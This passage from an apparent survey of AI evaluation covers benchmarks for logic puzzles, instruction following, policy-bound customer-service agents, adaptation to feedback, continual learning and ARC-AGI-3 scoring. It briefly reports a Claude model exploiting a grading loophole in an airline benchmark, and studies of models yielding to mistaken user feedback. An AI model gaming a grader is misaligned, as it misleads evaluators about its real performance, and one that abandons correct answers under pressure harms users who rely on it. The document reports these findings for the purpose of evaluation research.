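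Logic puzzles avoid most such ambiguities. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 generated puzzles about people living in a row of houses who differ in their names, drinks, hobbies and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, where N! is the number of ways to order N things. Three houses with three attributes give 216 arrangements, and six houses with six attributes give more than 10¹⁷.

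In the paper's small example, the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second house, so the milk drinker must live in the third and the cook in the second. Larger puzzles often require the solver to make an assumption, follow it to a contradiction, and go back.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 81.0 percent of the puzzles. It solved 97.2 percent of the smallest puzzles and 42.5 percent of the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without such training, solved 84.7 percent of the smallest and 1.0 percent of the largest. Longer reasoning evidently allowed models to solve much larger puzzles, though accuracy still fell with size.

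In another test, GPT-4o tried each puzzle 128 times. At least one attempt was correct for 69.1 percent of puzzles, but choosing answers by majority vote solved only about 38 percent. The model could often produce a correct solution but had no good way to identify it, even though a simple program can check a finished grid against the clues almost instantly.

### Many instructions in one answer

A program can also check whether an answer has exactly three sentences or mentions a given word twice. IFEval, an older test of such instructions, had 25 types of constraint, and some small models score above 80 percent on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had become good at those 25 types but not at following instructions in general. They wrote 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question, and combined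 them with real users' requests to make a 300-prompt test called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 percent.

Training one small model on constraints that a program can check raised its score from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench, but lowered its score on a general test of answer quality from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models prioritise the recipe and break the rule, whereas models with this training tend to prioritise the rule. The user also wants the recipe to be useful, which is much harder to check with a program.

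Newer models score higher on IFBench, but their ranking does not always match their general capability. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the benchmark, reported in May 2026 that Grok 4.20 scored 82.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 percent. The leading Claude models scored only 54.3 to 58.6 percent, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broad index of model capability. An employee of Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, explained that most laboratories do not focus their training on complex instructions and that progress in coding rarely improves this skill.

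Rankings on logic puzzles were similar to rankings on mathematics and competitive programming, as one would expect if constraint handling is a statistical indicator of general intelligence. Rankings on IFBench, however, did not match overall capability. Researchers should therefore not combine the two kinds of test into one score and assume that it measures a single ability.

### Keeping to rules through a conversation

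*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of rule-keeping, puts an agent in customer service. The agent gets a written policy, a database and tools for changing the database, and GPT-4 plays the customers. There are 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the flight and book another.

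At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. This check is quick and objective, but it misses some violations. For example, an agent can still pass if it processes a return without first asking for the confirmation that the policy requires.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2 percent of the shop tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. Some failures occurred because the agent forgot a rule. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should list every item before it starts. In one case, it exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other.

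Yao and colleagues also tested the models with the policy removed from the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points on the retail tasks, where common sense is usually enough, but by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on membership level and cabin. GPT-3.5's airline score barely changed, which suggests that it had made little use of the policy. Removing the policy is a good way to tell whether an agent follows a rule or just happens to comply with it.

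The researchers also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are 28 ways to choose two trials and 15 ways to choose two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k trials, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 percent.

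The older measure suits a programmer who can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. An airline's agent gets only one attempt per customer, and a wrong cancellation does harm even if the next customer gets the right answer. The airline therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task.

GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent in the shop. It would have been 61 percent if the model had always solved 61 percent of the tasks and always failed the rest, and about 2 percent if every task had a 61 percent chance of success on each attempt. The actual figure was in between, so an average score is a poor guide to how often customers with the same request will get different results.

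### Scores from newer models

Researchers have since made these tests harder or broader. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents a travel test based on real requests, in which an agent sometimes has to ask about unstated preferences or recognise that a task is beyond its abilities. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a new set of telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench, where the customer can also use tools and the agent must guide the customer's actions. *FraudBench* (2026) describes a further successor, τ-Knowledge, in which a bank's agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. In FraudBench's own test, the caller is a fraudster and the agent may be right to refuse.

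The table gives the highest later scores reported for five tests.

| Test | Main difficulty | High score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATURAL PLAN | Trips, meetings and calendars | At least 90% | GPT-5 |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar instructions | 83.3% | Grok 4.3 |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | Guiding a customer's actions | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| τ²-bench, airline | Complicated policy | 76.5% | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 |
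| TAU3-Bench | Customer service | 72.9% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |

The NATURAL PLAN figure is indirect, since it is the minimum score required for the planning point that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded to GPT-5. The IFBench score comes from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, and the others come from *Tau2 Telecom*, *Tau2 Airline* and *TAU3-Bench* on LLM Stats, a site that collects scores. There appear to be no published TravelPlanner or ZebraLogic scores for a flagship model of 2026, so the early results on these benchmarks should not be read as limits on current AI.

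The difference between the two τ²-bench scores is not mainly due to the models being different. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 also scored 99.3 percent on telephone support, almost 23 points above its airline score. The airline's more complicated policy could explain part of this gap. So could faulty grading, as with the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

The harness can also distort these scores. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because its harness included examples from the test. They later stopped adding new models to work on measuring reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that τ-bench is well suited to this work because its long dialogues show how errors build up and its explicit rules make violations clear.

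### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. They tested models on puzzles they could enlarge one step at a time by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who had to cross a river. They compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's V3.

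On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but does not prevent it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, objects that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a very long answer. The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, and a model can only write so much. The puzzle is also easier than the length of its solution suggests, because a short rule generates every move. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that prints the moves.

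Its other main objection is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people and the usual rules about who may be left with whom, six or more pairs cannot all get across. A grader that expects a list of moves will fail a model even if the model correctly says that the task is impossible. (The comment's acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, which has no bearing on whether the pairs can cross.)

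The objection about impossible puzzles invalidates the results for those puzzles but not for the rest. The objection about length is partly right, because rare slips can make accuracy fall steeply even when a model understands the puzzle. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 will complete all 1,023 moves for 10 disks only 36 percent of the time. Even at 0.9999, it will complete the 15-disk puzzle only about 4 percent of the time. But slips are still a real weakness in an agent that has to carry out a thousand steps without checking them. The results are better evidence about reliable execution than about reasoning.

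Later evidence suggests that the puzzle size at which models fail was not fixed. To earn its planning point, GPT-5 also had to score at least 90 percent on a separate test of stacking blocks, one of the kinds of puzzle in the dispute. This does not show that it could solve the largest puzzles on which earlier models collapsed, and it would presumably fail at some size too. A person reciting 32,767 moves from memory would also almost certainly make a mistake, so failing at some size cannot by itself count against general intelligence.

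### Handing the problem to a solver

An agent with a code tool can write the variables, values and conditions in a formal language, run a solver program on them, and translate the result back into English, instead of searching for a solution itself. Conventional solvers are extremely good at this kind of search. Lin and colleagues used one solver to confirm that each of their logic puzzles had exactly one solution, and another, Z3, to measure how hard the puzzles were by counting how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack.

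Solvers have never been considered generally intelligent, because someone else has to work out and state the problem for them. Zheng and colleagues point out that conventional planning programs require experts to describe each problem by hand in a special language. A solver cannot read an email from a traveller, find out which flights exist or notice that a condition is missing. A solver alone would not earn the point that Hendrycks and colleagues award for planning, since the problems are in English. Solvers, like timetabling software, therefore show that solving fully stated puzzles is not sufficient for general intelligence.

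A language model can do much of what the expert used to do. Researchers have had models translate ordinary requests into a planning language for a conventional planner to solve. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning tests, describes a similar division of labour for scheduling, in which a model uses a tool to look up each person's calendar and then plans with the results.

Such a system is most likely to go wrong in the translation, where the model can misstate the problem that the solver then solves correctly. If the model describes the London trip as 4, 5 and 7 separate days, the solver will correctly report that 16 days do not fit into 14. If the model leaves out the engineer's transit visa, the solver will return the cheapest route through a country she cannot enter.

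When a model uses a solver to do the searching, whether it has the ability depends on which ability is meant. The model has shown that it can recognise a constraint problem, state it correctly and choose a suitable tool, but not that it can search through millions of arrangements itself. The skills it has shown are closer to what people do. The people who wrote TravelPlanner's reference plans used search tools too, and took about 12 minutes on each plan. Few people could solve the largest logic puzzles in their heads, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence. A reasonable necessary criterion would therefore use problems that a competent adult can handle with ordinary tools.

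The rules of a test should make clear which ability it measures. Hendrycks and colleagues disable tools for their arithmetic test but give no such instruction for planning. Ablating the solver would show how much it contributes, but evaluators should also check who wrote the formal description. If engineers have built a harness with fixed fields for dates, prices and cities, they deserve much of the credit for a good plan. Such a system could work perfectly on requests that fit those fields but fail when a traveller mentions a visa, because it has no field for one.

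## Adapting to feedback

If the travel assistant leaves a visa out of a traveller's plan, she will probably point out the mistake, and the assistant can correct it. But it may still not check visas for the other five travellers. Adaptation requires a lasting improvement, and researchers who disagree about whether language models can adapt often disagree about how long the improvement has to last.

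### How long the change lasts

The shortest-lived change an agent can make in response to feedback is to correct one answer, such as by rebooking a traveller who objects to a 40-minute connection. Such a correction is not yet adaptation, but an agent that can't make one is unlikely to adapt.

An agent can also infer a rule and follow it for the rest of the session. After two complaints, it might stop offering short connections to anyone. To do better in the next session too, it needs a note or transcript of what happened and has to use it. Training the model on the complaints produces the most durable change because it alters the weights.

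Retrying at random can look like adaptation. An assistant that has a 30 percent chance of choosing an acceptable flight on each attempt, and learns nothing from its failures, will still find one within five attempts 83 percent of the time. To show that feedback helped, a tester has to compare the results with those from the same number of attempts without feedback.

An assistant can also fail by giving in to mistaken feedback. If a traveller wrongly insists that she needs no visa, the assistant should check the rule and keep its answer. An assistant that agreed with every objection would fix the mistakes users noticed, but it would also abandon its correct answers whenever users disputed them. A tester therefore has to dispute some correct answers too.

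### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Hendrycks and colleagues measure adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player must work out a hidden rule for matching each new card to one of four cards on the table, and is told only whether each match is right or wrong. Suppose the four cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The hidden rule is to match by colour for the first five turns, and then by number.

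| Turn | New card | Player matches by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two red crosses | Shape | Wrong |
| 2 | One green circle | Number | Wrong |
| 3 | Four yellow triangles | Colour | Right |
| 4 | Three blue stars | Colour | Right |
| 5 | Two yellow circles | Colour | Right |
| 6 | Four red stars | Colour | Wrong |
| 7 | One blue cross | Colour | Wrong |
| 8 | Three green triangles | Shape | Wrong |
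| 9 | Two blue triangles | Number | Right |

The player makes five errors, but only the one on turn 7 is an error of persistence. On turn 6 the player cannot know that the rule has changed. By turn 7 the feedback has ruled out colour, but the player uses colour again. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts an error as persistence when the player chooses a rule that feedback has excluded since the last rule change. It also counts the opposite fault, in which a player gets three cards right in a row and then stops using a rule that still holds.

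Some versions of the test include ambiguous cards. Two green crosses, for example, match the two green stars by both colour and number, so hearing "right" doesn't reveal which of the two rules applies.

If the test uses six rules in a row and no ambiguous cards, a player who reasons perfectly will make at most two errors per rule. That gives a total of at most 12 errors, and 8.5 on average, both below the limit of 15. A player who chooses among the four cards at random would make about 45 errors in 60 turns. A player who always matches by colour would make about 40 if each kind of rule applied a third of the time, and most of these would be errors of persistence. The total number of errors shows which players adapted, and the number of persistence errors helps explain why the others did not.

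The results for language models conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave text-only models 30 runs of 102 turns each, and all the models were substantially less accurate than people. People make fewer persistence errors once they have worked out the new rule, but the models' errors did not decline as a rule remained in force. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about models that accept images. GPT-5 then failed the test in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. The card-sorting evidence is mostly from 2025 and is too inconsistent to show whether current models have the ability.

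### Measuring improvement

When an agent gets several attempts at one problem, the simplest measure is the gain per round, which is how much accuracy rises after each piece of feedback. For a stream of different tasks, researchers plot a learning curve of score against the number of tasks completed.

Scores that rise over a series of tasks don't necessarily show that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high final score is even less informative. Suppose two travel assistants each plan 40 trips, and a grader scores each trip out of 100. Assistant A averages 80 and assistant B averages 55. The tester then repeats the trips, but before each trip clears everything the assistants have stored. A still averages 80, so it learned nothing from its experience. B falls to 40, so learning had raised its average by 15 points, even though it scored lower than A in both rounds.

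Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use this comparison to define gain. They divide it by the room for improvement, so that a system that starts near the maximum is not at a disadvantage:

normalised gain = (s − b) / (m − b)

Here s is the average score with experience, b is the same system's average when it starts each task afresh, and m is the maximum possible score. Assistant B's normalised gain is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 25 percent, and A's is zero. If A's learning curve rose from 70 to 90 because the trips got easier, its curve without memory would rise by the same amount and the gain would still be zero.

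A tester should also measure transfer to new tasks and loss of performance on old ones. If corrections about flights improve the assistant's choice of trains, it has learned something more general than a list of bad flights. If its hotel bookings get worse, that loss offsets the gain. Asawa and colleagues examine both effects by changing the conditions partway through a stream of tasks. Gain on the first task after a change, which they call stability, must come from older experience that still applies. Gain on later tasks, which they call plasticity, also reflects new feedback.

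The experience an agent learns from has to occur during the test. Many memory tests consist of questions about a finished history, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that these usually can't show whether the system acquired a new capability. It also describes real outcomes and users' corrections as better evidence of learning than an agent's own reflections, which the agent may store and later treat as facts.

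### Correcting one answer

Two papers from 2023 shaped research on how language models correct their mistakes. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent that fails at a task writes a comment on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside help did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. The findings are compatible because a Reflexion agent gets an outside signal, such as a failed program test, while the models in the second paper had none.

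That left open how well models use good outside feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on nine sets of problems. After each wrong answer, the model received one of three kinds: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation that the same model wrote after seeing the correct answer, or an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanations.

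Better feedback helped a great deal. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated for a model that used all the feedback. The best models were 15 to 25 percent below that estimate on the competition problems. An automated grader examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved and attributed 63 to 100 percent of the failures, depending on the test, to the model not using sound feedback. Human checkers agreed with the grader 96 percent of the time.

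The multiple-choice results need to be compared with guessing. On GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, Maverick reached 96.5 percent with explanations and 85.9 percent when told only that its answer was wrong. A program guessing at random would find the right choice within ten attempts about 94 percent of the time. Maverick did worse than that without explanations, probably because the models often repeated one or two choices they had already tried. The competition problems are much better evidence that explanations help, since their answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

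Jiang and colleagues also had models generate 25 answers in each round and discard those they had already given. Scores improved, but this method works even if an agent knows only that its earlier answers were wrong, so it is closer to efficient guessing than to understanding an explanation. They found no link between failure to use feedback and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and did not find the cause of the failure.

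The experiment could not show whether models give in to mistaken feedback, because they received feedback only when they were wrong. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested this with medical questions. Larger models usually kept a correct answer when a simulated user suggested wrong ones. They had more trouble when the right response was to decline to choose, and often picked a wrong answer after the user repeatedly suggested one. A travel assistant with this weakness might correctly say that it cannot confirm a visa rule, but then agree when the traveller makes a third guess.

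### Revising an answer as details arrive

People often leave out details and supply them later, which can make an earlier answer wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model may answer three hours. The user then mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, which means Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

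The model has to drop an earlier answer in response to new information, which adapting to feedback also requires. But the user never says the first answer was wrong, so this is not strictly a test of feedback.

Laban and colleagues found that fifteen models did 39 percent worse on average when they received a request in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the text explained little of the drop. The models also kept most of their ability to solve the problems. Over ten runs of each conversation, the score near the top of the range fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on it.

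In one variation, the user restated the whole request in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 percent on four kinds of task, up from 59.1 percent, but it had scored 90.9 percent when it received the same request in a fresh conversation. The remaining gap of about 14 points presumably arises because the earlier exchange is still in the context window. When a conversation has gone wrong, starting again with a complete request is better than adding another correction.

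To test how a model's own earlier replies affect it, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all but the last reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 percent. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most on tasks that required calling software tools and did harm on coding tasks, perhaps because the model's earlier drafts contained useful work. An agent would therefore need to keep some replies and drop others, and nobody has shown how it can tell in advance which to drop.

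The older failure persists in newer models. Li and colleagues found a gap between complete and gradual requests of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the conversations harder by having simulated users also change details they had already given and switch to related tasks. In each conversation, the user added details twice, revised them twice and switched tasks twice. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with a complete request and then with a changing one.

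| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |

GPT-5.5 lost less than GPT-5.1 in search and software repair but slightly more in primary-school mathematics. GPT-5.1's zero is largely due to the harness, which allowed 100 tool calls per message, and the model used them up searching through files. The software test had only 50 problems, so a difference of two or three points there means very little.

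Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do it. Laban and colleagues found good best-case scores, which fits this view. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) also supports it. Small models were trained, without a stronger model as teacher, to respond to a gradual request as they would to a complete one. On gradual requests, they then reached 92 to 100 percent of their performance on complete requests. The failure seems to be a habit that training can largely remove, at least in small models, so it is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

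### Learning from a stream of tasks

Several tests from 2026 measure whether agents improve over many tasks. In one of the six streams in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

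Asawa and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and harness, most of them five times. The table shows a selection. A score of zero matches the performance of GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100 is the maximum. Gain compares each system with itself.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% |
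| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Mem0, a searchable store | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% |

All of these systems learned something. With a notepad, Sonnet gained more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 but had the lower score, which shows why a test needs both measures. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than specialised memory. The full history clearly worked better than the notepads, but it gave GPT-5.4 practically the same gain as Mem0.

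Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Code achieved a normalised gain of 65.1 percent in forecasting sales, whereas no system learned much from a series of epidemiological studies, where misleading correlations obscured the pattern. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback, much like persisting with an old rule in the card-sorting test. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. It improved while conditions stayed the same but lost most of the benefit when they changed.

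*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In an example about computer chips, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip at level 1, and needs that list again at levels 2, 3 and 4. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7 percent of all levels and completing 23.3 percent of the tasks.

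This sounds worse than it is, because every level that an agent never reaches counts as a failure. An agent with a 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached would pass 46 percent of all levels and complete 24 percent of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. The score is therefore compatible both with an agent that doesn't improve from level to level and with one that improves just enough to keep up with harder assignments. Only a comparison with the same agent with its memory removed could distinguish between the two.

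The main experiment compared allowing one submission per level, with no diagnostic feedback, with allowing two, where the agent learned which broad category of requirement it had failed and could revise its work. Allowing two submissions raised completion rates by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better suited to measuring learning. It gives agents five streams of 100 subtasks, provides feedback after each subtask and lets them save or edit reusable skills, then compares the results with runs in which the agent does every subtask independently.

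An agent that saves lessons also has to find out which of them help. Xu and colleagues' system estimates how useful each note is by running a task with all the retrieved notes, then repeating it with one note left out at a time. If the agent succeeds with the full set but fails without a note about checking visas, for example, the system counts that note as helpful, and it counts the note as harmful if the agent succeeds only without it. This small ablation after every task gives much better evidence than crediting every note that was present, but it requires several extra runs.

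### Whether only changes to the weights count

*Continual Learning Exam* defines learning broadly enough to include all these systems:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The agent begins with weights θ and a stored state s, which includes its notes and skills. After an experience e, the update procedure U produces new weights θ′, a new state or both. In today's deployed agents the weights usually stay fixed (θ′ = θ), so all the learning is in s.

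The older definition of learning in neural network research counts only changes to a model's weights, and some people still accept it. Their best argument is that a model learning from its context is applying a skill it already had. Training taught it to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, and when it infers a sorting rule, it uses that skill without improving it, whereas changes to its weights can improve the skill.

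People also learn many things without becoming better learners. When someone finds out that prices are in cents, we call that learning without asking whether it made them cleverer. An agent's notes can also improve how it learns, if they include an instruction to test a rule on a second example before relying on it.

Where the change happens is also less clear than people in this dispute assume. Xu and colleagues update the weights of a small component that chooses notes, but not those of the main model. Someone who insists on weight changes would have to say whether changes to that component count.

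For a criterion of general intelligence, the qualities of an improvement seem to matter more than where it is stored. The improvement should last beyond the session, extend to new cases and continue to grow with experience. Learning in context does not last beyond the session by itself, although a harness can save the history and load it again. Notes can meet all three requirements in principle, but the gains in *Continual Learning Bench* are modest and its streams contain only tens of tasks. Those results do not show that changing the weights would work better, because neither that benchmark nor the main experiment in *Continual Learning Exam* included a system that updated its main model.

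### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a good reason for developers not to update a model's weights, because new training can overwrite an old skill even when the two do not conflict.

A simple model might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Its old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and the weights (1, 1) do this. Its new task is to answer 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task alone lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the error when the second input is 0. The weights are now (0, 1), and the model answers 1 on the old task instead of 2. The weights (0, 2) would perform both tasks, but training didn't reach them because it included no examples of the old task.

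If training alternates between old and new examples, a method called replay, the model will find (0, 2). Researchers have developed other remedies, many of them in 2016 and 2017. Some penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, some train the new network to reproduce the old one's answers, and some add new weights for each task. These methods reduce forgetting, but replay requires developers to keep old data and train on it again, and a network that adds weights for every task keeps growing. Large language models also forget. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which a handful of targeted edits to a model's weights added new facts, but further edits damaged its performance on unrelated questions.

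Richard Sutton is more optimistic and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Ordinary training gives a network random weights once, at the start. Continual backprop keeps resetting a small share of the units that contribute least, so the network always has fresh units for new tasks.

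Sutton and his co-authors developed the algorithm mainly for a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained on many tasks in a row becomes worse at learning new ones. A network could remain able to learn and still overwrite its old skills. Resetting only the least useful units should do little damage to existing knowledge, but it doesn't stop ordinary training from changing the useful ones, as happened to w₁ in the example. The solution Sutton has in mind must therefore involve more than the published algorithm. To demonstrate it, Sutton and Javed would need to train a large model on a long series of tasks, without replaying the old data, and show that it still performs the earliest ones as well as it did when it first learned them.

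## Learning an unknown game: what ARC-AGI-3 showed about memory and adaptation

In the card-sorting test, the player has to work out a rule but knows that the task is to match cards. Players start with less information in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, because nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5 percent, and by November one had scored 100 percent. Models improved a great deal in those eight months, but the scores also depended heavily on how much of their own earlier thinking agents could still see.

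### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games with at least six levels each. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

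The paper names four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The game cd82, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, requires all four. The player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in a corner. To do this, the player must press keys to find out what they do, work out how the bucket's position affects the result, guess that the pattern is the target, and choose the right series of turns and dips.

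The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps the others secret. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and 55 "fully private" ones for a competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so scores from different sets are not comparable.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, to check that people could play them. About ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only those games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the human score at 100 percent, but this is true only of the testers as a group. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game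 finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

### Counting actions

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. *Schema* (2026), a paper on one agent that plays the games, gives the rule for each completed level in this form, where h is the baseline and a is the agent's count:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that also takes 20 scores 100 percent, and one that takes 40 scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. At 100 actions, five times the baseline, the score is 4 percent and the harness stops the run. An agent that finishes in 10 actions scores 115 percent, the maximum, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Only actions that affect the game count, and there is no limit on how long an agent can reason between them.

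Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21. An agent that completed the first three levels at the human pace and then got stuck would score 6/21, or 29 percent. An agent that completed all six but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 percent. An agent may therefore get a low score because it was slow, even if it learned the game.

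The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level. In April ARC Prize replaced it with the median result among people who completed the level, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible. It also raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent, so that one slow level wouldn't ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Each level's baseline still excludes people who failed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

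### Winning a level without learning the game

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard harness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tested the same way in the spring, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. ARC Prize then reviewed 160 of these two models' attempts at the public games to find out why they scored so low.

The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to work out a rule of the game from it. In the game cd82, Opus had seen by its sixth action that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, yet it never connected this to the pattern in the corner. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks.

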